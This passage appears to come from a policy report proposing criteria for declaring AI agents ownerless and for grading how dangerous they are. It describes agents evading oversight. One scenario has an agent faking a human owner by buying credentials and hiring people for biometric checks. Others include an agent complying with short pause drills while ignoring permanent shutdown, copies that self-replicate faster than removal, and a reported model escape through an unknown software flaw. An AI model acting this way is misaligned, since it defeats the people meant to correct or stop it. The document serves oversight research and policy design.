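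A death certificate and a hosting company's record that nobody has logged in since the death would be two independent pieces of evidence that an agent is ownerless. Two unanswered emails would not be independent, because one abandoned mailbox could explain both. If the agent runs in a sealed processor, the processor's proof of which program is running could show that the program has no off switch, and the person who launched it could confirm in a confession that they kept no key.

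Under this draft, the Hugging Face agents and the Automaton with a named creator do not reach the endpoint. The self-funding Automaton and the escaped copy reach it once the time limit has passed and investigators have the evidence. Rathbun and the Thai intrusion remain unresolved because it is unclear whether a court could have found their operators. Even in unresolved cases, a hosting company need not prove that an agent has no owner before suspending it for attacking people.

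### Four difficult operators

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers what happens to agents on a blockchain when their owners die. Nothing there marks an owner's death, and the agent's wallet keeps paying. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035. The standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. If the heir does not claim the agent in time, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a commons.

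Under the draft endpoint, an heir prevents an agent from becoming ownerless only by taking it over within 14 days, so an heir who refuses the agent or has never heard of it does not count. Hu and Fangting also explain why investigators should be wary of relying on a death record alone. Attackers could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and then inherit the agents, so the fictional standard later adds a waiting period in which the owner can prove they are alive. Attackers have less reason to falsify a death record under the draft, because classifying an agent as ownerless does not give anyone its money.

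**An operator who pays but never checks.** Suppose the hobbyist pays $30 a month for the server by credit card. The card company knows the hobbyist's name, the password still works, and a court could order compensation. The only doubt is whether the hobbyist can learn of a problem. If the hobbyist doesn't read emails but can be reached by phone, the agent has a responsible human, though a negligent one. If no message can reach the hobbyist for 14 days, the agent counts as ownerless until one does.

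This rule is lenient, since a neglected agent can do as much damage as one whose owner has died. But a phone call to a living owner may be enough to end the neglect, and ordinary negligence law can deal with a hobbyist who gets the call and does nothing.

**A collective with no named member.** A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by online vote, often among holders of a cryptocurrency. A group can be in control without a boss. Chin and colleagues cite the mathematicians who published jointly as Nicolas Bourbaki and together set and achieved a goal. But a group that can't reach a decision, such as a deadlocked parliament, can't set goals.

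A DAO might need 200 votes to stop its agent but have attracted only 12 voters to each of its last three ballots. It fails because it is very unlikely to use its formal power to stop the agent. If 250 members vote regularly, the DAO can stop the agent, but it still fails if a court can't identify any member or organization to hold to account. That is harsh on a careful group, but the group could solve the problem by setting up a foundation with an address, assets and authority over the agent.

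**A paid front person.** Someone paid to register a stranger's agent can be identified and perhaps held accountable, but can't stop the agent. An investigator could test this by asking the front person to pause it on the spot. If they can't, they are not its responsible human, but someone else may be. The case stays unresolved, and the front person is the best lead to the real operator.

### Harmless agents and false owners

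One objection is that the draft would count harmless agents as harms. For example, a dead hobbyist's agent might keep posting accurate weather forecasts from a prepaid server for years. It would reach the endpoint by the fifteenth day, even if it hurt no one.

Whether that matters depends on what people do when an agent reaches the endpoint. Suppose shutting down such an agent costs its users $200 in lost forecasts, and 3% of similar agents eventually cause $10,000 of damage each. The expected damage is $300 per agent, so shutting them all down is worthwhile. If the typical damage is $4,000, the expected damage is only $120, and watching them would be better. Nobody knows the real figures, and until someone does, reaching the endpoint should lead to an investigation, with a shutdown only if the agent is dangerous. Dean Ball's warning that a ban would push honest agents into crime applies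 much less to an investigation.

Hu and Fangting compare ownerless agents to feral animals, which the law also treats unequally. The United States protects wild mustangs as part of its heritage, while authorities try to eradicate feral pigs. The comparison also suggests a reason to count agents that seem harmless individually. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States through normal hunting behavior. A large population of ownerless agents could likewise flood websites with messages even if none of them malfunctioned.

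The objection about false owners is more serious. If an agent without an owner attracts an investigation, operators will invent owners. In Hu and Fangting's scenario, even the agent invents one. It buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks on its behalf, and names a wallet of its own as the heir, in effect inheriting itself. They developed the scenario by playing both the regulators and the attackers with help from language models, so it is not evidence of how often this would happen. But they make the good general point that every new privilege for verified humans makes a fake human more valuable.

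The draft offers some protection against this because it tests what the supposed owner can do. An authority could hold unannounced drills in which the owner has one hour to pause the agent. A front person would have to reach the real operator each time. If front people failed 30% of drills, each would have a 0.7⁴, or about 24%, chance of passing a year of quarterly drills, so about three in four would fail at least one.

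Drills work less well if the agent controls its supposed owner. It could pause for an hour whenever an authority asked, because a short pause does little to disrupt it, and then ignore an order to stop permanently. A permanent shutdown is a more convincing test, but a regulator can hardly demand that of every honest business. Inspectors could instead meet the owner in person and watch them cut the agent off from its server and its money. That would be expensive, so it makes sense only for agents that could do a lot of damage.

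### How severity could rise

Agents that reach the endpoint can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control fit poorly when an agent has done little damage so far, so grading what an ownerless agent could do next may be more useful. The grades below come from the same synthesis as the draft endpoint.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Runs on one server with a known host | Runs on several hosts, or earns enough to cover its costs | Starts copies faster than others remove them |
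| Resources | Can pay for less than a month | Can pay for a year | Can hire people or rent many machines |
| Capability | Sends messages and publishes posts | Trades, makes contracts and writes software | Finds and exploits unknown software flaws |

Capability should count most, because a capable agent can acquire the other two. OpenAI reported that its models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the program Artifactory. An ownerless agent with that skill could start with $20 on a single server and break into other machines. A high capability grade would therefore justify suspending the agent immediately, even if its other grades were low.

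An agent's money is dangerous mainly because of what it can buy. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through the platform RentaHuman, which would extend an agent's reach beyond computers. But having money does not protect an agent from being cut off, so the right response to a rich agent on one known server is to freeze its money and call the host.

Persistence alone is the least urgent harm endpoint. If the weather agent ran on forty servers that nobody could find, it would be a nuisance, worth watching mainly because its behavior might change. Some persistent agents could still matter a great deal, even if they were rare. Qu and colleagues compare them to early malware and botnets, which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects.

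Running out of money does not necessarily stop an agent permanently either. Hu and Fangting describe a blockchain agent that freezes when its wallet is empty and resumes when anyone adds funds, perhaps decades later. Investigators should list such an agent as dormant, keep its evidence on file, and start counting the days again if it resumes.
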